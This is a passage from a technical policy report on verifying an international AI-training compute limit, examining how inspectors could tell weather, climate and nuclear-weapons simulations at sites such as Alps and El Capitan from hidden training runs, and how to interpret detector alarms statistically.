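Weather services once used computers that were too slow for large-scale training. Alps still has 1,024 computers with ordinary processors and no accelerators. CSCS's *A Research Infrastructure for science with extreme-scale data and computing needs* puts their combined speed at about 4.7×10^15 FLOP per second. At that speed, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take almost seven years.

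MeteoSwiss began forecasting on GPUs in 2016. *Redefining Weather Forecasting Systems* (Bianco, Kraushaar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first national weather service to do so. Its current model, ICON, has about 1.2 million lines of code, and programmers adapted it by adding about 21,000 instructions specifying which parts run on a GPU. Lapillonne and colleagues found that ICON ran 5.5 times as fast on eight A100 GPUs as on eight 64-core CPUs. They also note that weather services can use the same GPUs for machine learning, so a weather office now has an ordinary reason to buy AI chips.

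Number formats used to be another good clue. The GH200s in Alps have reached about 4.3×10^17 FLOP per second in 64-bit arithmetic, while their peak in 16-bit arithmetic is about 10^19, about 23 times as high. Heavy 64-bit use is therefore still evidence against efficient training, but ICON now mixes 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. *Boosting Earth System Model Outputs And Saving PetaBytes in their Storage* (2024) tests a program that uses a mixture of 64-bit and 16-bit numbers to imitate climate-model output.

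A chip can also produce 64-bit results on units built for low-precision AI arithmetic. The usual method, which Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues published in 2012, splits each number into short pieces, multiplies the pieces and adds the results. The same trick works in decimal. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 with a device that accepts only two-digit numbers, split them into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78:

1,234 × 5,678 = (12 × 56) × 10,000 + (12 × 78 + 34 × 56) × 100 + (34 × 78) = 7,006,652

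A 64-bit number must be split into about eight pieces to fit 8-bit units. One 64-bit matrix multiplication then takes at least 36 low-precision ones, even after dropping the products too small to matter. This is worthwhile only if the chip's AI units are far faster than its 64-bit units. On such chips, measurements of how busy the AI units are could look much the same for a scientific job as for training.

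This matters less for weather than for sciences that multiply large matrices, because faster arithmetic does little to speed up memory-bound atmospheric models. If an operator said a conventional weather model was keeping the AI units busy all day, inspectors would have good reason to ask for the code.

### Weather models that are trained

Some forecasting models are now neural networks trained on records of past weather. Training one is ordinary AI training, with gradients and weight updates, so a perfect detector would correctly flag it. Inspectors would then have to look at the size of the run.

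The leading models are small. Google DeepMind's GraphCast took about four weeks to train on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips, according to Lam and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has a similar model called AIFS. Lang and colleagues reported in 2024 that training it took about a week on 64 A100s. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the training time gives an upper limit for each run:

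GraphCast: 32 × 2.75×10^14 × 2.4 million seconds = 2.1×10^22 FLOP

AIFS: 64 × 3.12×10^14 × 0.6 million seconds = 1.2×10^22 FLOP

| Model | Training compute | Runs of this size in 10^24 FLOP | Runs of this size in 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | at most 1.2×10^22 FLOP | at least 80 | at least 8,000 |
| GraphCast | at most 2.1×10^22 FLOP | at least 47 | at least 4,700 |
| Apertus, 70 billion weights | about 6×10^24 FLOP | less than 1 | about 16 |

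An inspector doesn't need a precise measurement to distinguish training a model like GraphCast from a training run at the former US threshold. All the GH200s in Alps could do GraphCast's 2.1×10^22 FLOP in about an hour and a half. An operator who claimed to have used them for months to train one such model would be overstating the time needed by a factor of more than a thousand.

The draft treaty's lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, causes more difficulty. Both models may be above or below it, depending on how efficiently the chips ran. Weather services would probably have to seek approval for some of their training.

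These figures also cover only the final runs, and researchers usually train many versions of a model. Fifty runs the size of GraphCast's could add up to 10^24 FLOP without any of them breaking the rule. An operator could describe one large run as a series of small ones, so inspectors would have to check that each run started afresh instead of continuing from the previous run's weights. Training transcripts could show this.

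Running a trained weather model takes very little computing. GraphCast can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip, so an operator couldn't plausibly claim that making a few such forecasts a day kept a large cluster busy.

### Why a forecast is easy to check

MeteoSwiss runs two main forecasts, each as an ensemble, which is a set of slightly different simulations that shows how uncertain the forecast is. Bianco and colleagues give the schedule:

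| | Short forecast | Long forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 33 hours | 5 days |
| Simulations in the ensemble | 11 | 21 |
| How often it runs | every 3 hours | every 6 hours |
| Time allowed | 55 minutes | 45 minutes |

The computing time is predictable. In Lapillonne and colleagues' tests, eight ordinary processors took 525.8 seconds to simulate one hour of weather for the short forecast. Eight A100s are 5.5 times as fast, so they need about 96 seconds per hour of weather and should simulate 33 hours in about 53 minutes, just inside the limit. Inspectors would still need the current settings, because Bianco and colleagues say that each simulation in the short forecast uses eight GPUs, while Lapillonne and colleagues say twelve.

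The forecasts take at most 10 hours and 20 minutes a day. Every hour, the cluster also runs 41 one-hour simulations in two batches to bring in new observations. At the tested speed, that adds about 75 minutes a day, so the GPUs should be free for roughly half the day. Bianco and colleagues explain that MeteoSwiss keeps unrelated work off the production cluster because it could delay a forecast.

That free time is not enough for a banned run of 10^24 FLOP, which would take about three years, though a run of 10^22 FLOP would take only about 11 days. Hidden training on this cluster would also be conspicuous, because a power meter would show the chips working hard when the schedule has them idle. Inspectors could ask about the work without first identifying it. Some unscheduled work would be innocent, such as tests or extra forecasts during a storm.

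Inspectors could also confirm that the forecasts ran. ICON's code is open, and the public release includes the exact settings for the benchmark. The weather conditions at the edges of the Swiss model come from ECMWF, so inspectors could get this part of the input there instead of from the operator. Russo (2026) reports that the model behind the short forecast has also run on Google's cloud, which suggests inspectors could rerun it away from the operator's site.

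As with inference, rounding differences would probably keep a rerun from matching exactly. ICON's developers had the same problem when they compared the GPU version with the original. Their solution was a statistical test:

1. They run a short forecast several times on ordinary processors, each time making tiny changes to the input, typically in the last digits.
2. They measure how much the results vary for each quantity, such as temperature, and set a tolerance from that.
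3. They run the same forecast on GPUs. It passes if every quantity stays within its tolerance.

The developers use this to find programming mistakes, and nobody has shown that it would catch a dishonest operator. Inspectors could adapt it, but they would have to compare short segments, because small differences in a weather model grow until even a correct rerun no longer matches the original. The operator would need to save the model's full state at regular intervals and commit to hashes of it, as with inference records. At the tested speed, rerunning 30 one-hour segments would take about 48 minutes on eight A100s, and would very probably expose an operator who had faked a tenth of all segments.

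Comparing the published forecasts with the weather that followed takes less computing than rerunning the simulation, but it is a much weaker check. MeteoSwiss already scores its forecasts against 159 weather stations, but only a rerun could show that the published numbers came from ICON. An AI weather model might make forecasts of similar quality with a tiny fraction of the computing, and an operator could then train on the chips that were supposedly running the simulation.

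Even a successful rerun doesn't show where the original ran. If ICON can run on Google's cloud, an operator could compute the forecasts there and use its own chips for something else. Inspectors could compare the forecast times with the site's power draw and check whether the chips drew about as much power as they should when running ICON.

### Climate research has no natural size

A weather forecast has to be finished before the weather it predicts, which limits how much computing a weather service can use for it. Climate simulations have no such deadline, so researchers can always use more computing by simulating more years, running a larger ensemble or using a finer grid.

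MeteoSwiss's long forecast has 283,876 grid points, about 2.1 kilometres apart, and uses 20-second time steps. The short forecast has about 1.15 million points, 1 kilometre apart, and uses 10-second time steps. Halving the spacing requires four times as many points and twice as many time steps, so each hour of simulated weather takes about eight times as much computation.

Klocke and colleagues ran a kilometre-scale model on 8,192 superchips. At the speed they reached, a 30-year simulation would take about 119 days. The same chips could do about 3×10^25 FLOP of training in that time, more than 30 times the draft treaty's limit. A single plausible climate project could therefore be used to justify enough chip time for a very large training run.

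Inspectors can rerun segments of a climate simulation just as they can rerun a forecast. They would probably need more cooperation, because research groups often change their code, and a long simulation produces states that nobody can check against observations. Inspectors would also have to time the reruns, in case the operator exaggerated how long each segment took.

A hidden training run is harder to spot on open research clusters because they run many unrelated programs. *Platforms on Alps* explains that most of the computing on CSCS's general science platform goes to a programme for outside researchers. Santis also has a low-priority queue that uses spare capacity to run jobs for projects that have used up their allowance. Unlike the forecast cluster, such a site has no regular idle period in which a hidden job would stand out. Its 24-hour limit on most jobs doesn't rule out long training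 runs, since a run can stop and restart from a checkpoint.

Project accounts could help narrow the search. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 29,000 chip-days, or about 174,000 hours on a computer with four superchips. Daint has about 9 million such hours a year, so it has room for at most about 50 projects of that size. Inspectors could start with the largest projects and rerun samples of their work, while checking whether several smaller projects belonged to the same group. This would work best where the computing centre is honest and a user is hiding the training.

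### What researchers have tested on scientific jobs

No one has tested a published training detector on a production weather model. Rahman and Tajdari name no weather or climate code among their scientific runs, and Gargiulo and Kulp's non-AI recordings were also of simple programs. The detectors' false-alarm rate at a weather centre is therefore unknown.

Rahman and Tajdari cite Weakley and colleagues as evidence that telemetry can separate machine learning from other work. The paper they reference, *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage* (Weakley, Michael and colleagues, 2023), contains no classifier that does this. The researchers, at Indiana University, identified 645 programs that had run in GPU jobs on two university clusters. A panel of experts then judged 53% of them to be part of AI work, based on the programs and descriptions of the research projects. The AI programs ran for about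 1.16 million hours, compared with 0.69 million for the rest.

This shows that a computing centre can sort its users' jobs when it has honest records. It offers little evidence about users who give false descriptions, and none about sorting jobs by power or temperature. Weakley and colleagues also found that 53% of the 295,470 jobs that reserved GPUs never used them, so an inspector can't treat reserved GPU time as proof that the declared job used the GPUs.

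Over 99% of the AI runs used Python, but Python may not remain a useful sign of AI training. *A Python Dynamical Core for Operational Numerical Weather Prediction* (Hupp, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python version of ICON's central calculations that runs 4–8% faster than the existing GPU code. MeteoSwiss plans to use this version for its forecasts once it meets the agency's requirements.

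*Comparing Power Signatures of HPC Workloads* (Govind, Bhalachandra and colleagues, 2023) compared power measurements from real simulation and machine-learning jobs on Perlmutter, a US government supercomputer. The simulations typically drew more power on average, but the machine-learning jobs had regular power swings, which the researchers linked to the start of each new pass through the training data. Large language models are often trained with only about one pass through most of their data, so the runs that matter most may not show these swings.

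Readings from an external power meter can be used to identify some scientific programs if those programs have been measured before. *Recognizing HPC Workloads* tested this on a standard set of small benchmark programs. On a score that counts both missed and mistaken identifications, the method reached 98% for versions that share one memory, but 85% for versions whose processes send each other messages, as ICON's do. *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads* describes a system, built by researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, that sorts supercomputer jobs by their power use and allows for new patterns. This is closer to what inspectors need at a research site, where new programs appear all the time, but the system is designed to manage energy, not to find disguised training.

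ICON's basic time step probably would not trigger the site-meter detector. At the tested speed, the short forecast completes nearly four steps a second, faster than the 0.3–1.7 Hz range that Kimpson and colleagues search. Communication takes only about 8% of the running time, so the power swings may also be small. However, some parts of a weather model run less often than every step and could produce slower swings.

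Better data for a test already exist. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Austin and colleagues, 2026) analyses readings that staff collected across Perlmutter with an Nvidia monitoring tool. Rahman and Tajdari say this tool can report how busy a chip's tensor cores are, which their own nine readings don't include. Only authorised users can get the Perlmutter data. CSCS could run a more direct test, since it knows which of its chips are running ICON and which are training Apertus.

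## What can be checked at a nuclear weapons laboratory?

Inspectors at a nuclear weapons laboratory could count its chips and measure its electricity use, but at the largest laboratories neither check would rule out a training run of 10^24 FLOP. The best checks at a weather centre involve reading the code and rerunning part of the work, but no nuclear state is likely to let a rival do either with a weapons simulation.

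The work also takes a lot of computing and never ends. The United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has since used simulations to judge whether US warheads are still safe and reliable. NNSA (2024) describes three decades of increasingly powerful computers built for this purpose. Weapons scientists can always use more computing by adding detail or running more cases, as climate scientists can, but they can't show outsiders the results as climate scientists do.

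Even the timing of the work may be sensitive, because a sudden burst of computing could suggest that a laboratory had found a fault in a warhead. A laboratory could therefore refuse most of an inspector's questions for legitimate reasons, whether or not it was hiding anything else. The state is also the operator, so inspectors have no independent provider's records to consult.

### El Capitan

The largest US weapons computer is El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California. LLNL's *Reference Systems* lists 44,544 AMD MI300A accelerators, each of which combines a GPU with ordinary processor cores. The machine is in the laboratory's Secure Computing Facility and is a primary platform for the NNSA's weapons simulation programme. Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025) reported that it was formally dedicated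 to national security work in January 2025.

El Capitan's published peak speed of 2.8×10^18 FLOP per second greatly understates what it could do for AI, because that figure is for 64-bit arithmetic. AMD gives the MI300A a peak of 61.3 trillion FLOP per second in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and 980.6 trillion in the 16-bit arithmetic used for training. That is 16 times as fast, and almost the same as an H100. If the chips reached 40% of their 16-bit peak, as assumed for other sites, the whole machine would deliver:

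44,544 × 9.806×10^14 × 0.4 = 1.75×10^19 useful FLOP per second

At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 66 days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that developers commonly reach about 50% of peak speed when training, which would cut the time to 53 days. At 30%, which may be more realistic for a machine designed for simulation, the run would take 88 days.

A 66-day run would take up 18% of the machine's year, and the weapons programme's staff would probably notice the loss. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take only 16 hours, or about 0.2% of the year. The laboratory could probably fit that in without delaying any important weapons work.

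### AI work that the laboratories declare

The US weapons laboratories openly use AI, so inspectors who found signs of it there would not necessarily have found a violation. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and equip them with AI. According to NNSA (2026), the mission's first product was Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle that the laboratories designed with help from AI and the supercomputers El Capitan and Venado. They dropped it from 32,000 feet in two successful tests in May 2026.

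Two more machines, Mission and Vision, are due to be fully deployed at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2027 and 2028. NNSA (2026) says their Nvidia Vera Rubin hardware will support both simulation and AI agents. Horwath (2026) reported in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* that Los Alamos and Sandia National Laboratories will also lead 13 Genesis Mission projects on subjects including fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

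The NNSA's announcements of Aires Tide and the Los Alamos machines don't give the amount of training involved. Using a finished model to help design a vehicle would be inference, and training a small scientific model might fall below the draft treaty's thresholds. But an agreement would have to require the laboratories to declare how much training they do, because otherwise inspectors couldn't tell permitted training from forbidden training, even with a perfect detector.

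Harack recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. LLNL could do some of this with existing equipment. Its separate AI and simulation cluster, Matrix, has 112 H100s and would need more than eight months for a run of 10^24 FLOP. If the laboratory did all its AI work on clusters like Matrix, it could let inspectors see those clusters without giving them access to El Capitan. But the purpose of the Genesis Mission is to combine AI with the laboratories' largest machines.

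The boundary of a sensitive site is also becoming less clear. In June 2026, the NNSA announced a cloud system for secret nuclear weapons data, set up with Amazon Web Services (NNSA 2026). If such a system shared a building with ordinary commercial computing, inspectors might be barred from part of an otherwise open data centre.

### Comparable machines in China

Much less is public about the computers China uses for weapons work. China's fastest known supercomputer, LineShine, is at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen and has declared civilian uses. It ranked first in the TOP500 list of supercomputers in June 2026 and again in November, with El Capitan second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

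The ranking is incomplete because operators choose whether to submit their results. James (2026), in *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, writes that China had been absent for years before LineShine's entry. China had stopped submitting its fastest machines around 2021, and outsiders knew of two of them, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, only through scientific papers.

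LineShine has no GPUs. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes Chinese-designed processors with matrix arithmetic units built into their ordinary cores. These processors can train AI models as well as run simulations, so inspectors who counted only GPUs would record LineShine as having no AI capacity. Its declared projects include climate forecasts, earthquake simulation, drug discovery and training models of how atoms interact.

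The table compares the two machines using Dongarra's figures and AMD's 16-bit speed for El Capitan. The training times are again based on an assumed 40% of peak speed.

| | El Capitan | LineShine |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit speed on the TOP500 benchmark | 1.8×10^18 FLOP per second | 2.2×10^18 FLOP per second |
| Peak 16-bit speed | 4.4×10^19 FLOP per second | 1.1×10^19 FLOP per second |
| Power | 36 megawatts | 42 megawatts |
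| Time for 10^24 FLOP | 16 hours | 2.6 days |
| Time for 10^26 FLOP | 66 days | about 9 months |

LineShine is faster than El Capitan at 64-bit simulation but has only a quarter of its speed for AI. The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* reports that LineShine came fourth on a benchmark designed to resemble AI work. This suggests that a weapons laboratory could, in principle, buy a computer that suits its simulations but is much less useful for training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists a similar option, moving non-AI work onto chips that aren't specialised for AI. This option would help more with a limit of 10^26 FLOP than with one of 10^24, which LineShine could still reach in a few days.

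### What power readings would reveal

States have accepted foreign instruments at nuclear weapons sites before. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured the size of nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) contrasts very intrusive arms-control inspections, such as those under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, with the remote monitoring network for the nuclear test ban. Remote monitoring works for explosions because they shake the ground far away. Computing leaves few traces outside the building, so inspectors would need some equipment at the site.

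A power meter on El Capitan's supply would show when the machine was running and how hard. The reference page *El Capitan* puts the machine's power at 34.8 megawatts at peak and 30 megawatts during the ranking benchmark. At 30 megawatts, a run of 10^24 FLOP would use about 480 megawatt-hours, while a full year of operation would use about 263,000. A monthly energy total would therefore reveal almost nothing about a run of that size. It could reveal a large expansion of the site or a false claim that the machine had been switched off.

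Power readings taken often enough to show the rhythm of AI training might also reveal weapons secrets, since researchers can recognise some scientific programs from their power use. An inspector might learn when the laboratory ran a certain weapons code, how long each run took, and whether the code had changed. The laboratory could safely release hourly averages, but these would not show the rhythm. This conflict is the main reason for sealed instruments that analyse the readings and report only the result.

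Even the slow meter needs safeguards against tampering by the owner and spying by the inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests tamper-evident packaging, cameras, and inspections for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. Inspectors would read the meter's log on site under the owner's supervision, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at civilian nuclear plants. The owner could take apart a random sample of the meters to make sure they recorded nothing else.

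### Limiting the links between machines

An agreement could limit how fast groups of chips exchange data. If El Capitan were divided into groups of 1,000 accelerators with only slow links between them, one group would need about a month for a run of 10^24 FLOP, compared with 16 hours for the whole machine. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing any weapons data.

This restriction would also interfere with the machine's main purpose. The NNSA built El Capitan for simulations of "unprecedented resolution", and a simulation spread across many thousands of chips has to exchange data at every time step. Training can run over slower links, because methods like DiLoCo need only occasional exchanges. A limit strict enough to prevent such training would therefore probably make the largest weapons simulations impossible.

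Limits on outside network connections would be easier for laboratories to accept, because they already isolate their classified computers. These limits could make it harder for El Capitan to contribute to a training run at another site, or to send out a finished model. They would not stop a laboratory from training and using a model inside the same secure building. Someone could also carry the model out on a storage drive, and inspectors might not be allowed to search people leaving a weapons laboratory.

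### Counting chips under managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a way to let inspectors into a secret building without showing them everything. Any member state can request a challenge inspection of a site where it suspects a violation. The inspected state can't simply refuse, but it can negotiate managed access, which lets it protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The convention lists measures it may take:

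- It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers.
- It can restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals covered by the convention, or their breakdown products.
- It can ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings or rooms at random instead of seeing them all.
- In exceptional cases, it can let only individual inspectors into certain areas.

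If the state withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden area isn't being used for a violation. The convention's routine inspections also have rules to protect confidential information. Challenge inspections are less well tested, because no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

The same approach would work well for counting chips. The laboratory could pause its secret work, clear the memory, turn off the screens and let inspectors walk along the rows of cabinets. According to the *El Capitan* page, the machine has 87 cabinets, which works out at 512 accelerators in each. Inspectors could count the cabinets and open a random selection. If the laboratory had put undeclared chips in five of the 87, opening 20 would give inspectors about a 74% chance of finding at least one of the five.

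A physical count is more reliable than published figures. LLNL's page lists 44,544 accelerators in El Capitan, but it also lists 11,424 computers for ordinary jobs, each with four accelerators, which would make 45,696. The two figures may come from different dates, but the difference of 1,152 chips would matter to an inspector because that many could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in less than a month.

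Counting AI chips could rule out a banned training run at a small laboratory, but not at one with a supercomputer such as El Capitan. A count may be most useful for revealing whether a state is adding AI chips to a weapons site because inspectors can't look closely there.

Managed access is less suited to finding out what the chips have been used for. Chemicals can leave traces in pipes and soil long after production stops, while a finished computation may leave nothing once the operator clears the memory. The convention allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site. In that time, the operator could complete six runs of 10^24 FLOP on El Capitan and erase the evidence. Inspectors would need instruments that stayed at the site between visits.

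### Instruments that report only yes or no

Nuclear arms-control researchers have worked on the similar problem of confirming that a sealed container holds a real warhead without revealing the warhead's design. A detector can measure the gamma rays and neutrons that come through the container, but the full readings could reveal secrets about the weapon. The researchers' solution, called an information barrier, puts the detector and a simple computer inside a shielded enclosure. The computer compares the readings with agreed conditions, and the inspector sees only a green or red light.

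Two kinds of test can run behind the barrier. An attribute test checks general properties, such as whether the object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether there is more than an agreed amount. A template test compares the object with a recording from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed attribute tests under the Trilateral Initiative between 1996 and 2002. In 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian specialists an attribute test on a secret plutonium component. The two countries never put the system into regular use.

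Inspectors have used simpler instruments in practice. Under New START, the US–Russian arms treaty that took effect in 2011, they could use a neutron detector to confirm that an object declared non-nuclear was in fact non-nuclear. They learned little else about the object because the detector measured only neutrons.

A sealed instrument at El Capitan could apply either kind of test to the machine's power readings without showing inspectors the readings. Kimpson and colleagues' rhythm detector could serve as an attribute test, and Kimpson's one-class detector could serve as a template test based on recordings of declared weapons work.

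The template test is hard to rely on at a weapons laboratory because even a little secret training in the reference recording can hide later training from the monitor. Inspectors can't watch classified simulations closely enough to rule out such training while the recording is made. New weapons codes would also set off the alarm until the laboratory made another recording.

The attribute test does not need the reference recording, but nobody outside the laboratories knows how often weapons simulations would look like training. A laboratory could test the instrument on its own codes and report the false-alarm rate. Inspectors would have to trust that figure, and a laboratory that wanted a less sensitive instrument could exaggerate it.

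Warhead tests also have the advantage that plutonium always emits gamma rays at the same energies, which no state can change, whereas an operator can change a training run's power pattern with software or batteries. A warhead test also usually confirms that something is present, while an inspector at El Capitan wants to confirm that training is absent. Harack lists this imbalance among the general difficulties of AI verification, because one example can prove that something happened, but proving that it never happened requires an account of everything else.

 

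A counter on the chip's matrix units might work better than a power reading. On a benchmark that imitates the memory-bound calculations common in simulation, El Capitan reaches only 0.6% of its 64-bit peak, according to Dongarra's figures. Work like that would leave the units for low-precision matrix arithmetic almost idle, while training would keep them busy. The laboratory could claim that it was using the low-precision units to imitate 64-bit arithmetic, and inspectors couldn't dismiss the claim outright, even though the method would bring little gain in speed on the MI300A. That chip's 8-bit units are 16 times as fast as its 64-bit matrix units, but even a more efficient 2025 version of the method needs about 14 to 16 matrix multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic to replace one in 64-bit.

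The instrument could add up this arithmetic and report once a month whether the total was below an agreed limit. Inspectors would receive 12 reports a year, compared with about 105,000 from a detector that reported every five minutes, so the instrument could leak far less about the laboratory's schedule. But it would need secure hardware that doesn't yet exist, and declared AI work would use up part of the limit.

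Both sides would also have to trust the instrument. The inspectors need to know it doesn't just show green whatever it measures, and the laboratory needs to know it isn't storing secrets. Once the instrument has handled secret readings, the laboratory won't let it leave. One solution is to build several identical copies and let the inspectors choose at random which to install and which to take home and dismantle.

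### An exemption with a size limit

The parties could instead agree not to inspect certain weapons computers, provided that each state's exempt machines stayed below a fixed size. Inspectors would need to count the chips but not monitor their use. They would miss any training on those machines, so the size limit determines how much hidden training the parties would have to tolerate. The table assumes chips like El Capitan's that do nothing but train for a year at 40% of their peak speed.

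| Exempt accelerators | Largest possible hidden run in a year |
|---|---|
| 80 | 10^24 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1.2×10^25 FLOP |
| 8,000 | 10^26 FLOP |
| 44,544 (El Capitan) | 5.5×10^26 FLOP |

An exemption small enough to keep the draft treaty's ban enforceable would cover only about 80 chips, too few to be useful for a modern weapons programme. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the parties could exempt about 8,000 chips, or less than a fifth of El Capitan. If they exempted the whole machine, they would have to accept that a state might secretly complete a run more than five times that limit each year by giving up all its weapons work on the machine.

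Panda argues that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking, and that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political rather than technical. On that view, a capped exemption might be acceptable if it made an agreement possible and the state would have to give up important weapons work to abuse it. This argument is reasonable for a training run that takes months, but much weaker for one that takes 16 hours.

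### Keeping exported chips away from weapons work

Governments have also faced the reverse problem of keeping computer chips sold for other purposes out of weapons laboratories. The United States put the China Academy of Engineering Physics, China's main nuclear weapons research institute, on an export blacklist in 1997. Data Center Dynamics' *China's nuclear weapons lab has bought US chips for years despite bans* describes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found the institute had still bought chips made by companies such as Intel and Nvidia from resellers in China at least a dozen times since 2020.

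The *Journal* also found at least 34 of the institute's papers from the previous decade that mentioned using American chips. Nuclear experts judged that at least seven concerned maintaining nuclear weapons. The blacklist restricted who could buy the chips, but it gave the United States no way to track them after a sale to someone else. Inspectors with a register of serial numbers and the right to count chips at the laboratory would have had a better chance of noticing them.

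The United States later applied similar controls to computing centres. The Federal Register's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) named seven Chinese organisations, including the supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, and set a presumption that the government would refuse licences for exports to them. Five years later, the Shenzhen centre had the world's top-ranked supercomputer, LineShine, built with Chinese processors. A seller can attach conditions only to machines it supplies, so inspectors would need China's agreement to gain access to LineShine. China would probably expect similar access to El Capitan in return.

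## What should inspectors conclude from an alarm?

Inspectors should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, because even a very accurate detector will give mostly false alarms if it monitors enough chips and few operators cheat. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in the IAEA's checks on civilian nuclear plants. Such an anomaly starts an agreed procedure, and its cause may turn out to be an honest mistake or a necessary change of plan.

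### From one chip to ten thousand

Kimpson's current monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. That sounds tolerable, but at the same rate a site with 10,000 chips would produce:

10,000 × 24 / 8.8 = about 27,000 false alarms a day

If each false alarm took five minutes to check, the site would need about 280 people working eight-hour shifts. But the test chip was mostly idle. For token generation, Kimpson calculates an upper limit of 6.3 false alarms an hour, and at that rate the same site would have 1.5 million a day.

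Inspectors can ignore most of these alarms, because a forbidden run needs many chips for a long time. At this site, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take all 10,000 chips for about three days, or 1,000 chips for a month. Inspectors could therefore look for chips that raise alarms hour after hour. If false alarms occur at random, a chip running only declared work has a 10.7% chance of raising at least one in any given hour, and the chance of it doing so every hour falls quickly as the number of consecutive hours grows.

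| Consecutive hours with an alarm | Chance for one honest chip | Expected number among 10,000 honest chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | 1,074 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 115 |
| 4 | 0.013% | 1.3 |
| 6 | 0.00015% | 0.015 |

Suppose inspectors act only when at least 100 chips have raised alarms in each of four consecutive hours. Chips doing only declared work would almost never meet that condition by chance. A hidden training run on 1,000 chips would easily meet it unless the operator kept moving the work between chips. To catch that, inspectors should also watch the total number of alarms. The rule delays detection by four hours, which is acceptable when the fastest possible run takes three days.

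However, the table is correct only if one false alarm doesn't make another more likely. In practice, the causes of false alarms often persist. Kimpson's detector flagged 0.1% of idle windows on one day and 9% on the next. If a chip that has just raised a false alarm had a 90% chance of raising another in the following hour, the expected number of chips with false alarms in four consecutive hours would be about 780 instead of 1.3, and inspectors would be investigating constantly.

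An operator usually runs the same software on thousands of chips, so an update that changed their power draw could set off false alarms on all of them at once for days. A large training run would produce the same pattern. Counting alarms across more chips wouldn't help inspectors tell the two apart, because the update would affect every chip. Kimpson tested a single chip, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen. To find out, inspectors would have to monitor whole sites during a period when they had other reasons to believe that nobody was training.

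### How likely is an alarm to be real?

A site meter produces far fewer alarms because one meter covers the whole building. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, a day of monitoring caught 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise, with an intended false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Even with these rates, the probability that an alarm is real depends on how often sites hide training.

Suppose inspectors watch 100 sites for 100 days, or 10,000 site-days, and hidden training takes place on 1% of them. The detector catches 87 of those 100 site-days and raises about 10 false alarms on the other 9,900. So 87 of 97 alarms, or about 90%, are real.

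If only one site-day in 10,000 involves hidden training, then over 10,000 site-days the detector catches 0.87 cases on average and still raises about 10 false alarms. Only 8% of alarms are then real, although the detector's detection and false-alarm rates have not changed.

Bayes' rule gives the same result for any detection rate d, false-alarm rate f and share p of site-days with hidden training:

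chance that an alarm is real = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

The false-alarm rate is uncertain. The three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.05% to 0.44%, and an alarm is much stronger evidence at the low end of that range than at the high end.

| Site-days that hide training | Chance an alarm is real if f is 0.05% | If f is 0.1% | If f is 0.44% |
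|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 64% | 47% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15% | 8% | 2% |

Nobody knows which row of the table will apply to a future agreement. A good detector could move inspectors to a lower row, because most operators who expect to be caught won't try to hide training. An inspectorate may therefore be doing its job well even if nine out of ten alarms turn out to be false.

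The absence of an alarm is also weaker evidence than it seems. If one site-day in 100 hides training, a day without an alarm lowers the chance that the site is hiding training from 1% to about 0.13%. A second day without an alarm adds very little, because 25 of the 200 disguised runs that Kimpson and colleagues simulated scored so low that the test would probably never have flagged them. Inspectors who treated each day as an independent test would think that only 1.7% of disguised runs could escape detection for two days, when the true figure is about 12%.

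### Combining different kinds of evidence

Evidence is easier to combine using odds. An alarm from the site meter is 870 times as likely at a site that hides training as at an honest one (87% divided by 0.1%). If the odds of hidden training were 1 to 9,999 before the alarm, they are about 0.087 to 1 after it, which corresponds to the 8% probability in the table.

Independent evidence multiplies the odds again. Suppose an employee also reports hidden training, and such reports are 50 times as likely at a cheating site as at an honest one. The odds of cheating rise to 4.35 to 1, a probability of 81%, though neither the alarm nor the report would have been convincing alone.

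*Verifying International Agreements on AI* groups the possible evidence into six "largely independent" layers:

1. Security features inside AI chips could sign records of the chips' work.
2. Network taps could copy a sample of the data passing between chips.
3. Power meters and other sensors could show how much work the chips did, while inspectors rerun some of the declared jobs.
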